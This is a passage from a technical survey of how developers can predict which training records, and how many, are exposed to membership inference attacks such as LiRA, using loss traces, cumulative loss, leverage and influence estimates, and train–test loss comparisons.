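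If the developer randomly crops or mirrors the images during training, she needs an extra pass through the unaltered data after each epoch to record the losses. The losses saved during training come from altered copies, and the model may have memorised the original image without responding in the same way to those copies. The extra passes raised the time by about 19%, to 24.8 seconds, which is still short compared with training LiRA's 256 shadow models.

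The developer must decide to save the losses before training begins, because she cannot recover the trace from a finished model. She could train a second model in the same way and use its trace instead. The agreement-based results suggest that this would identify many of the records that such models usually expose, but it would reveal less about chance exposures in the model she is about to release.

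LT-IQR also has no natural threshold. A score of 2.1 means that the record's quartiles differ by 2.1, but it doesn't indicate whether LiRA would flag the record. The ranking shows the developer which records are most at risk but not how many are vulnerable, so she cannot tell whether to protect 250 records or 5,000. Pollock and colleagues suggest that a few shadow models, or the loss traces of test records, might help set a cut-off.

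The models in these experiments are image classifiers, and LiRA worked well on most of them. Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's power by attacking models that were overconfident on their training records. A developer who regularises strongly should therefore expect fewer vulnerable records than the 9.7% in the main experiment. The results with clipped gradients suggest that LT-IQR would also be less precise, even if it still outperformed the other predictors.

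Attackers have also tried to use loss traces, although they normally see only the finished model. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the attacker trains a new model to imitate the target, a process called distillation. The attacker measures the record's loss on the imitation after each epoch and combines this substitute trace with the record's loss on the target. The method is meant to distinguish members from non-members when their final losses are equally small. The developer faces the same difficulty but has the real trace.

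### Cumulative sample loss

A separate line of research uses the loss history to estimate memorisation instead of attack success. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose the cumulative sample loss, the sum of a record's losses over training:

CSL = Σ ℓₜ, summing over the training steps *t*.

In practice, a developer adds up a record's losses, one from each epoch. Dividing the sum by the number of epochs gives the mean loss and leaves the ranking of records unchanged.

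They compared CSL and several other measures with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang had computed from thousands of models. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. Input sensitivity is the size of the input gradient averaged over training, and forgetting frequency is how often the model gets a record wrong after getting it right.

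| Measure | CIFAR-100, all records | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all records | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Input sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

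CSL has the highest correlation in every column. It also takes little computation, whereas averaging the curvature over training takes up to 14 times as much as training alone, by Ravikumar and colleagues' count.

However, no measure ranks the most memorised records well. CSL can separate memorised records from ordinary ones but is a poor guide to their order. Ravikumar and colleagues emphasise a different statistic, cosine similarity, which makes the results look better. For the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet records, curvature has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the memorisation score but a correlation of only 0.05. When all the scores in a group are high, even a measure that gives every record the same value has a high cosine similarity with them.

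Ravikumar and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which goes through the time the model takes to learn a record:

1. They define a record's learning time as the first step at which its squared input gradient norm, averaged over training so far, falls below a threshold.
2. They show that the input gradient cannot exceed a multiple of the parameter gradient. Training drives the parameter gradient down, so it indirectly drives the input gradient down as well.
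3. They prove that the average memorisation score of a group of records is at most a constant times the group's average learning time, plus a small term.
4. They prove that this multiple of the learning time is in turn limited by the group's average CSL.

Together these steps give

average memorisation ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ) / *L*,

where *L* is the highest possible loss, β limits how much leaving out one record can change any loss, and ξ is an offset that brings CSL into the right range.

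The inequality rules out a high average memorisation score for a group with a low CSL, but a group with a high CSL may also have a low score. For example, the invented record that the model never fitted has the highest mean loss of the three, 2.50, but its memorisation score is zero if leaving it out would change nothing. The theorem also cannot quantify the memorisation of any single record, because it concerns group averages and does not supply a value for ξ in advance.

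A test with mislabelled images shows more clearly what the loss history adds to the final loss. Ravikumar and colleagues gave between 1% and 10% of the records in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a wrong label, then measured how often a mislabelled record scored higher than a correctly labelled one. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, CSL ranked the mislabelled record higher 98.7% of the time. The figure was 65.3% for one minus the final probability of the given label, which ranks records exactly as final loss does. The network had presumably fitted many of the wrong labels by the end of training, so their losses were no longer unusually high.

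The first epoch at which the model predicted a record's label correctly was useless for this purpose, at 49.5%. A model can be right once by luck and wrong again in the next epoch. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses a stricter version, the first step after which the prediction stays correct. The paper describes this measure's correlation with the original memorisation score as moderate, though the measure agrees well with Feldman and Zhang's estimate of that score.

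Mislabelled records suit CSL because almost all of them are hard to learn. Predicting which records are exposed to LiRA is harder. Pollock and colleagues tested mean loss, which ranks records in the same order as CSL, and its precision in the top 250 was 36%, compared with 61% for LT-IQR. Mean loss is high for records that are hard to learn, whether or not the model eventually learns them, but LiRA is less effective on those the model never learns.

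Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the average loss over epochs to estimate memorisation. Do and colleagues included running totals of entropy and of correct predictions among their substitutes for the memorisation score. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* proposes the cumulative sample gradient, which sums input gradients instead of losses over training and adds negligible computation. This measure may share mean loss's weakness as a predictor of attacks, because a record that the model never fits can keep a large gradient until the last epoch.

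## Leverage: why error alone does not determine vulnerability

A developer who didn't save the loss traces can't tell from a record's final loss alone what the loss would have been without training on that record. In linear regression, however, she can calculate it exactly from the final loss and the record's leverage, which measures how strongly the record pulls the fit towards itself.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé use this fact to build a predictor in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*. They work out the theory for linear regression, extend it to neural networks by approximation, and compare the resulting rankings with LiRA's.

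### Leverage in linear regression

A linear regression predicts a number *y* from a record's features *x*, using the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. Let *X* be the table of all the training records' features, with one row per record. The leverage of record *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *x*ᵢᵀ (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ *x*ᵢ.

From here on, *h* denotes the leverage, a single number, and not the feature vector from the section on gradients. It equals how much the model's prediction for the record rises when the record's own *y* rises by 1. At a leverage of 0.02 the prediction barely changes, and at 0.5 it moves half as far as *y*. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all *n* records add up to the number of weights *p*, so the average is *p*/*n*.

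With one feature and no constant term, the formula reduces to *x*ᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared feature values, so leverage does not depend on *y*. Suppose four records have a feature value of 1 and a fifth has a value of 4. The squares add up to 20, so the leverage is 0.05 for each of the four similar records and 0.8 for the unusual one.

The missing loss follows from a short argument. Let *e*₋ be the error on the record of a model trained without it. Suppose the developer adds the record to the training set, but first sets its *y* to exactly what that model predicts. The fit doesn't change, because the new record already lies on it. She then moves *y* to its true value, a distance of *e*₋, and the prediction follows by *h* · *e*₋. The remaining error is

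*e* = (1 − *h*) *e*₋.

Statisticians have used this identity since the 1970s to check a regression's predictions without refitting it. With squared error as the loss, the gap between the record's loss without and with training on it is

*e*₋² − *e*² = *e*² (2*h* − *h*²) / (1 − *h*)².

Here are two invented records on which the trained model has the same error:

| Leverage | Error with training on the record | Error without | Loss with | Loss without | Gap |
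|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

No ranking by loss can separate these records, but training lowered the loss on the high-leverage one more than 70 times as much.

Ranking records by loss can also put them in the wrong order when their leverage differs. If a model trained without these two records had an error of 1 on each, training on them would reduce their losses to 0.96 and 0.25. The record with the loss of 0.25 has higher leverage and is more exposed.

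### Exposure averaged over training sets

The formula for the gap describes one training set, whereas LiRA's shadow models train on many. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore fix one record and let the others vary at random. They assume that the features follow a normal distribution and that *y* is a linear function of them plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Two properties of the fixed record then matter. Its structural error ε is the distance of its *y* from the true linear function. Its population leverage is

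*h̄* = *x*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x*,

where Σ is the covariance of the features. This is the record's squared distance from the centre of the population, measured in units of the usual variation in each direction. To first order, the expected gap is

2ε² *h̄* / (*n* − *p*).

With 10,100 records and 100 weights, the denominator is 10,000 and the average *h̄* is 100. A record with that *h̄* and a structural error of 1 has an expected gap of 0.02. Doubling its distance from the centre quadruples *h̄* and raises the gap to 0.08. Doubling its error instead has the same effect on the gap. If the error is zero, only a much smaller term remains, about 0.0002 when σ is 1. The expected gap is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set.

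Under the same assumptions, even the best possible attack on a record's loss badly exposes the record only if its features are unusual and it is hard to predict. When *n* is much larger than *p*, training on a record multiplies its loss by about (1 − *h*)², so the attacker looks for losses that are unlikely to be so small without training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identifies a record whose structural error is five times σ 0.7% of the time if its leverage is 0.02 and 12% of the time if its leverage is 0.5. It identifies a record with a leverage of 0.5 and no structural error only 0.2% of the time.

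### The influence function and the Newton step

Most other models have no exact formula, so Dorseuil and colleagues approximate the weights that training without the record would have produced. Let *g* be the gradient of the record's loss with respect to the weights, and *H* the Hessian of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

The influence function treats *H* as if it stayed the same when the record leaves. The weights then shift by *H*⁻¹*g*, and multiplying this shift by the slope of the record's loss gives an estimated gap of

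*g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*.

The Newton step first subtracts the record's own contribution to the curvature, *H*ᵢ, which gives

*g*ᵀ (*H* − *H*ᵢ)⁻¹ *g*.

Its name comes from Newton's method, which searches for the bottom of a curve by fitting a parabola and jumping to the parabola's lowest point. Here the method is applied to the loss on the remaining records and makes one jump, starting from the trained weights. Both formulas assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss.

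In linear regression the estimates are 2*e*²*h* for the influence function and 2*e*²*h* / (1 − *h*) for the Newton step. For an error of 0.5 they compare with the true gap as follows:

| Leverage | Influence function | Newton step | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0103 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 24.75 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the Newton step gives the exact new weights when the loss is quadratic. Its estimate in the table is still too low because it converts the change in weights into a change in loss using only the slope at the old weights. A developer using linear regression could add the missing term, *e*²*h*² / (1 − *h*)².

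In logistic regression with two classes, the influence function gives

(*y* − *p̂*)² *h* / *w*, with *w* = *p̂*(1 − *p̂*),

where *p̂* is the predicted probability that *y* is 1. The leverage formula now weights each record by its own *w*, and the Newton step again divides the estimate by 1 − *h*. Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed how accurate the two methods are for logistic regression with normally distributed features and many more records than weights. For the removal of one record, the Newton step's typical error in the weights grows as *p*/*n*² and the influence function's as *p*^(3/2)/*n*², leaving aside constants and logarithms. With 100 weights, the influence function's error would be roughly ten times as large.

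Rubinstein and Hopkins found a similar difference on real data in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025). They trained logistic regressions on the outputs of frozen image and audio networks and on word counts from emails. They then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the records and compared the predicted effects with the actual effects after refitting. The influence function usually underestimated the effect. Dividing each record's influence by 1 − *h* largely corrected this, and the correction mattered most when the model had many weights relative to the number of records. The two methods agreed under strong regularisation.

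The correction matters for a ranking only when some records have high leverage, because it raises the estimate by just 2% at a leverage of 0.02 but doubles it at 0.5.

### How the estimates correct the gradient norm

The squared length of the parameter gradient is *g*ᵀ*g*. Both estimates insert an inverse Hessian between *g*ᵀ and *g*, which divides the gradient's component in each direction by the curvature in that direction. When many records constrain the weights in the same direction, the curvature there is high, so the gradient's component in that direction adds little to either estimate.

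Suppose the gradients of a pigeon photograph and a rare-bird photograph both have a squared norm of 4. The curvature is 1,000 in the direction of the pigeon's gradient, because the training set contains hundreds of other pigeon photographs, and 10 in the direction of the rare bird's. The influence function divides the squared norm by the curvature, which gives 4/1,000 = 0.004 for the pigeon and 4/10 = 0.4 for the rare bird. GLiR's standardised distance is similar but uses the covariance of the gradients in place of the Hessian.

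In a classifier's last layer, where the gradient is the error vector times the feature vector, this weighting replaces the feature vector's length with its leverage. A long feature vector that many records share therefore no longer raises the score.

### The case for using only the last layer

Dorseuil and colleagues apply the estimates only to a network's last layer, partly to reduce computation. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has ten million rows. The last layer is a linear model that takes the feature vectors as inputs, so with 384 features and 8 classes, its Hessian has only 3,072 rows, and the developer inverts it once for all records.

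The other reason is that influence functions are unreliable in deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested them on a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when the network was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

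*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to three causes. An influence function describes what happens if training continues from the current weights, whereas retraining starts from random weights and may end at different ones. The damping that makes the Hessian invertible also keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones. Finally, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the model would change if the record were removed but the model's other predictions stayed much the same.

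Bae and colleagues' defence of influence functions is of little use to a privacy auditor, because LiRA trains its shadow models from scratch. But it does support restricting the calculation to the last layer. A regularised logistic regression has only one minimum, so continuing training and retraining from scratch lead to the same weights, and in their tests influence functions matched retraining well for such models.

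Training is random, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The paper justifies influence functions without assuming a single minimum, but it also reports records whose removal changes the variance of a model's output much more than its average. LiRA uses both the means and the variances of its "in" and "out" curves, so an estimate of the average change in loss can miss part of a record's exposure.

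Results for language models are also mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without texts containing a given fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions could find those texts. Texts with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. This experiment concerns a record's influence on the model's output for other texts, whereas membership inference depends on its influence on the output for the record itself.

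Using only the last layer means assuming that the feature vectors would have been the same without the record. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut missed the memorised records because it relied on the same assumption. The estimates could fail in the same way on a network whose features have shifted to fit an outlier, and Dorseuil and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores what the earlier layers learned.

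In their experiments, a full-network influence function was no improvement. On CIFAR-10, its top 1% contained 15% of LiRA's top 1%, compared with 24% for the last-layer version and 17% for plain loss. It also took more than two hours per model instead of 30 seconds. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the calculation converged only after the researchers added a damping value of 10 to the curvature in every direction. If two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, damping turns these into 11 and 10.01, which removes nearly all the information about which direction is unusual.

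### Eight tests against LiRA

Dorseuil and colleagues tested the last-layer estimates on eight combinations of dataset and model. For each combination, they trained 200 shadow models and 16 target models on random halves of the data. They ranked records by LiRA's average success rate over the shadow models. The table shows the share of LiRA's top 1% of records that appeared in each predictor's top 5%. A random ranking would find 5% of them.

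| Dataset and model | Loss | Gradient norm | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells), new last layer on a frozen network | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| California Housing, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| California Housing, ridge regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
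| UCI Energy (buildings), neural network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| SST-2 (film reviews), BERT with all layers trained | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| SST-2, new last layer on a frozen BERT | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

At least one estimate beats loss in seven of the eight tests, but the improvement is clear in only four: both CIFAR datasets, BloodMNIST and the neural network for California Housing. On the ridge regression and the fully trained BERT (a language model), the difference is smaller than the variation between target models.

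On CIFAR-10, LiRA's top 1% is about 250 of the 25,000 members. A developer who protected the 1,250 records with the highest Newton-step scores would cover about 157 of those 250, compared with 134 if she chose by loss. The advantage is proportionally larger on shorter lists. When the predictor's list and LiRA's list each contain 1% of the records, the Newton step identifies 26% of LiRA's list and loss identifies 17%. When each list contains 0.1% of the records, or 25, the figures are 15% and 4%. Over the whole dataset, the two predictors have almost identical rank correlations with LiRA, 0.814 and 0.813, so these correlations don't show the Newton step's advantage in identifying the most vulnerable records.

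The improvement is small for ridge regression, a lightly regularised linear regression, even though the theory fits it best. The California data have only eight features and about 8,000 training records, so the average leverage is around 0.001 and almost no record can affect its own prediction much. Leverage is useful only for the few extreme cases. Of the 0.1% of records that are most exposed, 38% are also in the top 0.1% by influence function, compared with 6% by loss.

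On the ridge regression, the results in the table's gradient-norm column are identical to those for loss at every list length. The input gradient norm would produce this pattern, because in a linear model it is the error times a constant. The parameter gradient norm also depends on the length of *x* and should rank the records differently. If the baseline is the input gradient, the table doesn't directly measure how much the Hessian adds beyond the parameter gradient.

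For the classifiers, Dorseuil and colleagues also tested the entropy of the model's output, which, like the confidence margin, ignores the label. With both lists at 1%, entropy identified 10% of the most exposed records in CIFAR-10 and 15% in BloodMNIST, compared with 17% and 33% for loss. They did not test LT-IQR, so it is unclear which predictor is best for a developer who has saved loss traces.

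The results hardly changed when Dorseuil and colleagues used a different ground truth, ranking records by LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The Newton step then identified 67.0% of the top records on CIFAR-10 and 37.5% on CIFAR-100. However, all their training sets were random halves of a fixed pool, a design that Jälkö and colleagues found inflates estimates of vulnerability.

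The estimates also work for records that the model hasn't trained on, so a developer can check a record before adding it. For a linear regression, the adapted estimate is 2*e*₋²*h*₋ / (1 + *h*₋), where *e*₋ is the model's error on the record and *h*₋ is the leverage formula with the record left out of *X*ᵀ*X*. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the Newton version found 78.8% of the images in LiRA's top 1%, and plain loss found 74.6%. Loss found only 53.7% on members, because training on a record lowers its loss.

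### Where the estimates fail

In the only test of the eight where loss beat both estimates, the researchers trained a new last layer on a frozen BERT. Restricting the estimates to the last layer can't be the cause, because no other layer changed and the estimates did best on BloodMNIST with the same kind of training. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the BERT model learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell. If so, few records were exposed and the ground truth was mostly noise. With 200 shadow models, an attack that guesses at random would succeed more than 58% of the time on about 1% of records by chance, and no predictor can identify those records.

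The estimates also did worse than loss on a larger problem, a ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. Loss identified 22% of LiRA's top 1%, the influence function 19% and the Newton step 18%. Some of these models had fitted up to 99% of their training records. The leverage scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the losses, against 0.59 on CIFAR-100, so they added little information. The factor *w* in a classifier's leverage may explain this. When the model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, *w* is almost equal to the remaining probability, which also determines the loss. If that is the reason, leverage will help least with the models that fit their training data most completely.

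An approximation may have made the ImageNet result worse. With 2,048 features and 100 classes, even the last layer's Hessian has 204,800 rows, so the researchers approximated it with a product of smaller matrices.

The estimates agree less well with RMIA than with LiRA, especially in regression. LiRA compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it, and the estimates approximate that difference. RMIA instead compares the record with others that could have taken its place. The estimates still agree with RMIA better than loss does in all eight settings. On the small UCI Energy dataset, the top 1% is only a handful of records, and the estimates' recall varied between target models by about 33 percentage points, nearly as much as the average recall.

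Where the estimates work, they take little computation. On CIFAR-10, scoring all of one model's records took 30 seconds, while training the 200 shadow models took 13 hours.

### Distance to the nearest neighbour

A developer can measure how unusual a record is without computing a Hessian, by taking the straight-line distance from its feature vector to the nearest other one in the training set. In *On the Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Privacy of Deep Learning*, Tobaben, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) report that more isolated records were more vulnerable on four of the six datasets in the gradient-norm experiment. This held at every false positive rate they tried and with both of their networks. But they again grouped the records into bins, so the results don't show how many of the most isolated records an attack would identify.

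A record can be far from its neighbours and still have low leverage. Suppose a single feature takes the value −1 for 50 records, +1 for another 50, and 0 for one record. The lone record is one unit from its nearest neighbour, but in a linear regression with a constant term its leverage is only about 0.01, because the other records already determine the line at that point. A more flexible model could bend to fit the lone record, so distance might be the better predictor of vulnerability for that model.

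Suppose two records far from all the others have identical features, but one has a *y* of 0 and the other a *y* of 1. Each is at distance zero from its nearest neighbour, which suggests that both are safe. If no other record constrains the fit there, the model predicts 0.5 for both, and each has a leverage of 0.5 and an error of 0.5. Leaving either one out would double its error to 1, making the gap 0.75, the same as for the high-leverage record in the earlier table. Distance fails here because it ignores both the label and the model's error. Two identical mammograms with conflicting diagnoses would be an example.

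## Predicting the vulnerability of a whole model

A developer choosing between trained models needs to know how many records an attack would expose in each, which a ranking of records by vulnerability does not show. The usual measure is LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A model's developer can estimate how many training records an attack will expose without training shadow models, by comparing the model's losses on the training set with its losses on a test set. If the test records come from the same population as the training records, their losses show roughly what the training set's losses would have been if the model had not been trained on it. This comparison works only for groups of records, but that is enough to estimate a count.

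### The generalisation gap

The simplest such comparison is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on training and test records. Yeom and colleagues showed that the gap attack's advantage equals the accuracy gap, and they also derived a formula for regressions with normally distributed errors. Under this formula, if the standard deviation of the errors is twice as large on new records as on training records, an attacker who knows both standard deviations has an advantage of 32%.

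*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) reports that the best attack's advantage was always between half the gap between training and test accuracy and the full gap. Later experiments exceeded the upper limit. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, a gap of 10 points. LiRA's average accuracy of 63.8% corresponds to an advantage of 27.6 points, and even the plain loss threshold reached 18.8 points.

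The gap between training and test accuracy is also an average of memorisation scores. A record's memorisation score is the rate at which models label it correctly when trained on it, minus the rate when trained without it. Averaged over the training set, the first rate is the training accuracy, and the second is the expected test accuracy of a model trained on one record fewer. Because the gap is an average, it does not show how unevenly the scores are spread across records.

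Suppose two models each have 10,000 training records and a 2-point gap between training and test accuracy. In the first, training on any record raises its chance of being labelled correctly by 2 points. In the second, training changes the model's labels from always wrong to always right for 200 records and makes no difference to the rest. LiRA would identify many of those 200 as training records, but hardly any of the records in the first model.

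Carlini and colleagues found that the gap tracked LiRA's area under the curve across three image datasets. It did not track the attack's success at low false positive rates. At those rates, their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than their ImageNet models, even though the ImageNet models had a gap of 35 points.

In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) attacked more than 1,000 models and concluded that better generalisation directly reduces LiRA's success. Their individual results show that the relationship is loose. The models in the table are all ResNet-18s, but they differ in how the researchers altered the training images or when they stopped training.

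| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 100% | 76.6% | 23.5 | 19.6% |
| Mirrored images | 98.8% | 72.6% | 26.2 | 4.5% |
| Mirrored images with patches erased | 98.9% | 81.4% | 17.5 | 4.6% |
| Stopped early | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| All alterations combined | 94.9% | 89.2% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

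Two models with gaps of about 17.5 points differ almost thirtyfold in exposure, while the last two have very different gaps but are equally safe. Part of this variation may come from the attack. Rahmani and colleagues found that an attacker who copied the target's training method could do up to five times better when the method was simple, but worse when the method combined every alteration.

*Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) reports that models with larger generalization gaps are easier to attack overall, but that the relationship reverses among models of the same type of architecture. A developer who compares several versions of one network and picks the one with the smallest gap could therefore choose a more exposed model.

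*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) examines which records remain exposed in models that generalise well, and finds that they are often outliers within their class. The paper also tests label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full confidence in each label. On shopping records, label smoothing raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 88.5% and left the gap between training and test accuracy almost unchanged, but the attacker's advantage rose from 13.9% to 16.4%.

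No generalization gap, however small, guarantees safety. Yeom and colleagues proved this by constructing a malicious training procedure. For each training record, the procedure uses a secret key to compute an artificial input and an arbitrary label, and makes the model give that label for that input. Anyone with the key can then identify almost every member by computing a record's artificial input and checking the model's answer. The model's accuracy and gap barely change because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the artificial ones. Ordinary developers do not train models this way.

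### Two parts of LiRA's signal

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distributions of training and test losses. It develops the theory for Gaussian process regression, which predicts a bell curve for each record instead of a single number.

Let *y* be the record's true value. Models trained without the record predict a curve with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out, and models trained with it predict one with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. The logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio is then

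½ log(σ_out² / σ_in²) + (*y* − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (*y* − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²).

The first term, the variance-ratio term, measures how much more certain the model becomes after training on the record. The other two form the residual term, which measures how much closer the prediction moves to the true value.

Suppose a record's true value is 2, and models trained without it predict 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If training on the record moves the prediction to 1.9 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, the variance-ratio term is 2.3 and the residual term is 1.5. Their sum, 3.8, is the log of the likelihood ratio, which is about 45. If training moves the prediction only to 0.1 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, the variance-ratio term is zero, the residual term is 0.2, and the likelihood ratio is 1.2.

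Image classifiers are closer to the first case. Each photograph contains information that few others do, so training on it can settle the model's answer. Dodd and colleagues found that training their language models on a text changed the variance much less. They give two reasons for this. The model already learns most of what a given text contains from near-duplicates, and the text's loss is averaged over many words or word fragments, most of which reveal nothing about membership.

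### The missing tail

Most of an image classifier's losses are close to zero, for members and non-members alike. The two groups differ in the tail of high losses, which contains many non-members but few members, because the model has learned to fit the members that would otherwise be there. Dodd and colleagues call this tail-to-head migration. Using shadow models, they confirmed that the members LiRA scored highest had low losses on the target model but high losses on models trained without them.

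The developer cannot see which of her low-loss training records came from the tail. She can estimate how many did:

1. Compute the loss of every training and test record.
2. Set a threshold τ that only 0.1% of the training records exceed.
3. Find the share of test records whose loss exceeds τ.

The result is the loss attack's true negative rate (TNR), the share of non-members that a loss threshold correctly identifies when it wrongly rejects 1 member in 1,000. Without training on them, the same share of the training records would have exceeded τ. Only 0.1% still do, so

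share of training records that moved = TNR − 0.001.

This assumes that training never raises a member's loss from below the threshold τ to above it. If 1,500 of 10,000 test records exceed τ, the TNR is 15% and training moved about 1,490 of 10,000 training records from above τ to below it.

LiRA does not find all of the moved records, so Dodd and colleagues estimate its true positive rate by multiplying the TNR by a slope, which they fitted to models they had attacked with LiRA. The slope grows with the strength of the attack. They derive a logarithmic formula for it from runs with 8 to 64 shadow models. The formula gives a slope of 0.75 for 128 models and 0.875 for 256, and implies about 0.62 for 64. A TNR of 15% then corresponds to a true positive rate of about 9% with 64 shadow models and 13% with 256. If the slope is the share of moved records that LiRA finds, it cannot exceed 1, so the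 formula must fail beyond about 512 shadow models, where it reaches 1.

The loss attack's success at identifying members at false positive rates up to 0.1% had no predictive value in the same experiments. The attack is useful here because the number of non-members it identifies indicates how many members a stronger attack could find.

### When the two distributions are symmetric

If training barely changes the model's certainty, the training and test losses form two similar bell curves, one shifted slightly from the other, with no missing tail to count. For this case, Dodd and colleagues use the loss attack's area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random training record has a lower loss than a random test record.

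Let *d* be the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2) and TNR = Φ(*d* − 3.09),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 3.09 corresponds to the 0.1% threshold. Both depend only on *d*, but the AUC measures it more precisely. With *d* = 0.5 and 10,000 test records, the AUC is 64% and uses every record, whereas the TNR is 0.5% and rests on about 50 records. The sampling error in *d* is about 0.015 from the AUC and 0.05 from the TNR.

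LiRA detects more members than *d* suggests, because its shadow models correct for differences in difficulty between records. If those differences account for three quarters of the variance, removing them halves the standard deviation and so doubles the effective *d*. With *d* = 0.5, LiRA would then have a true positive rate of 1.8% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The conversion from AUC to exposure therefore depends on how much the records vary in difficulty, and may differ between collections of texts.

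The AUC is less suitable for image classifiers because it also counts small reductions in the losses of typical records, which rarely expose anyone at a strict false positive rate. For example, two models could both have a TNR of 20%. In one, the remaining test records are indistinguishable from training records, and the AUC is about 60%. In the other, a random training record has a lower loss than a random remaining test record 60% of the time, and the AUC is about 68%.

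To choose between the statistics, the developer draws a bell curve with the mean of the test losses and the standard deviation of the training losses. She then finds *s*, the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curve of this distribution and that of the test losses. She uses the AUC if *s* is at most 0.5 and the TNR otherwise.

Dodd and colleagues' five language models had values of *s* between 0.05 and 0.07, and their 37 image classifiers had values between 0.35 and 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 therefore assigns the AUC to the image classifiers with the lowest values. Dodd and colleagues also tested the rule on 41 models trained with RelaxLoss, a defence that makes training and test losses more alike. Over all 83 models, the rule's typical error was 6.0 percentage points at its best threshold, compared with 7.4 for always using the TNR and 7.8 for always using the AUC. Choosing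 the better statistic for each model with hindsight would have given an error of 5.2 points.

### Tests on image classifiers and language models

The main test covers 10 image architectures, with 270,000 to 86 million parameters, and the MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA with 64 shadow models on each combination and fitted one line per statistic. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical distance between the predicted and measured true positive rates, so an RMSE of 0.036 means 3.6 percentage points.

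| Statistic | RMSE | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Loss attack's TNR | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| RMIA with two shadow models | 0.046 | 0.91 |
| LT-IQR, as an attack (AUC) | 0.068 | 0.80 |
| Loss attack's AUC | 0.068 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.086 | 0.68 |
| Gap in average loss | 0.101 | 0.56 |

The TNR did better than an attack that needs two extra models, and the accuracy gap has more than twice the TNR's error. LT-IQR does poorly here, but it is meant to rank the members of one model. Dodd and colleagues also attacked checkpoints saved during training, with accuracy gaps from almost zero to more than 50 points, and the TNR remained a good predictor throughout.

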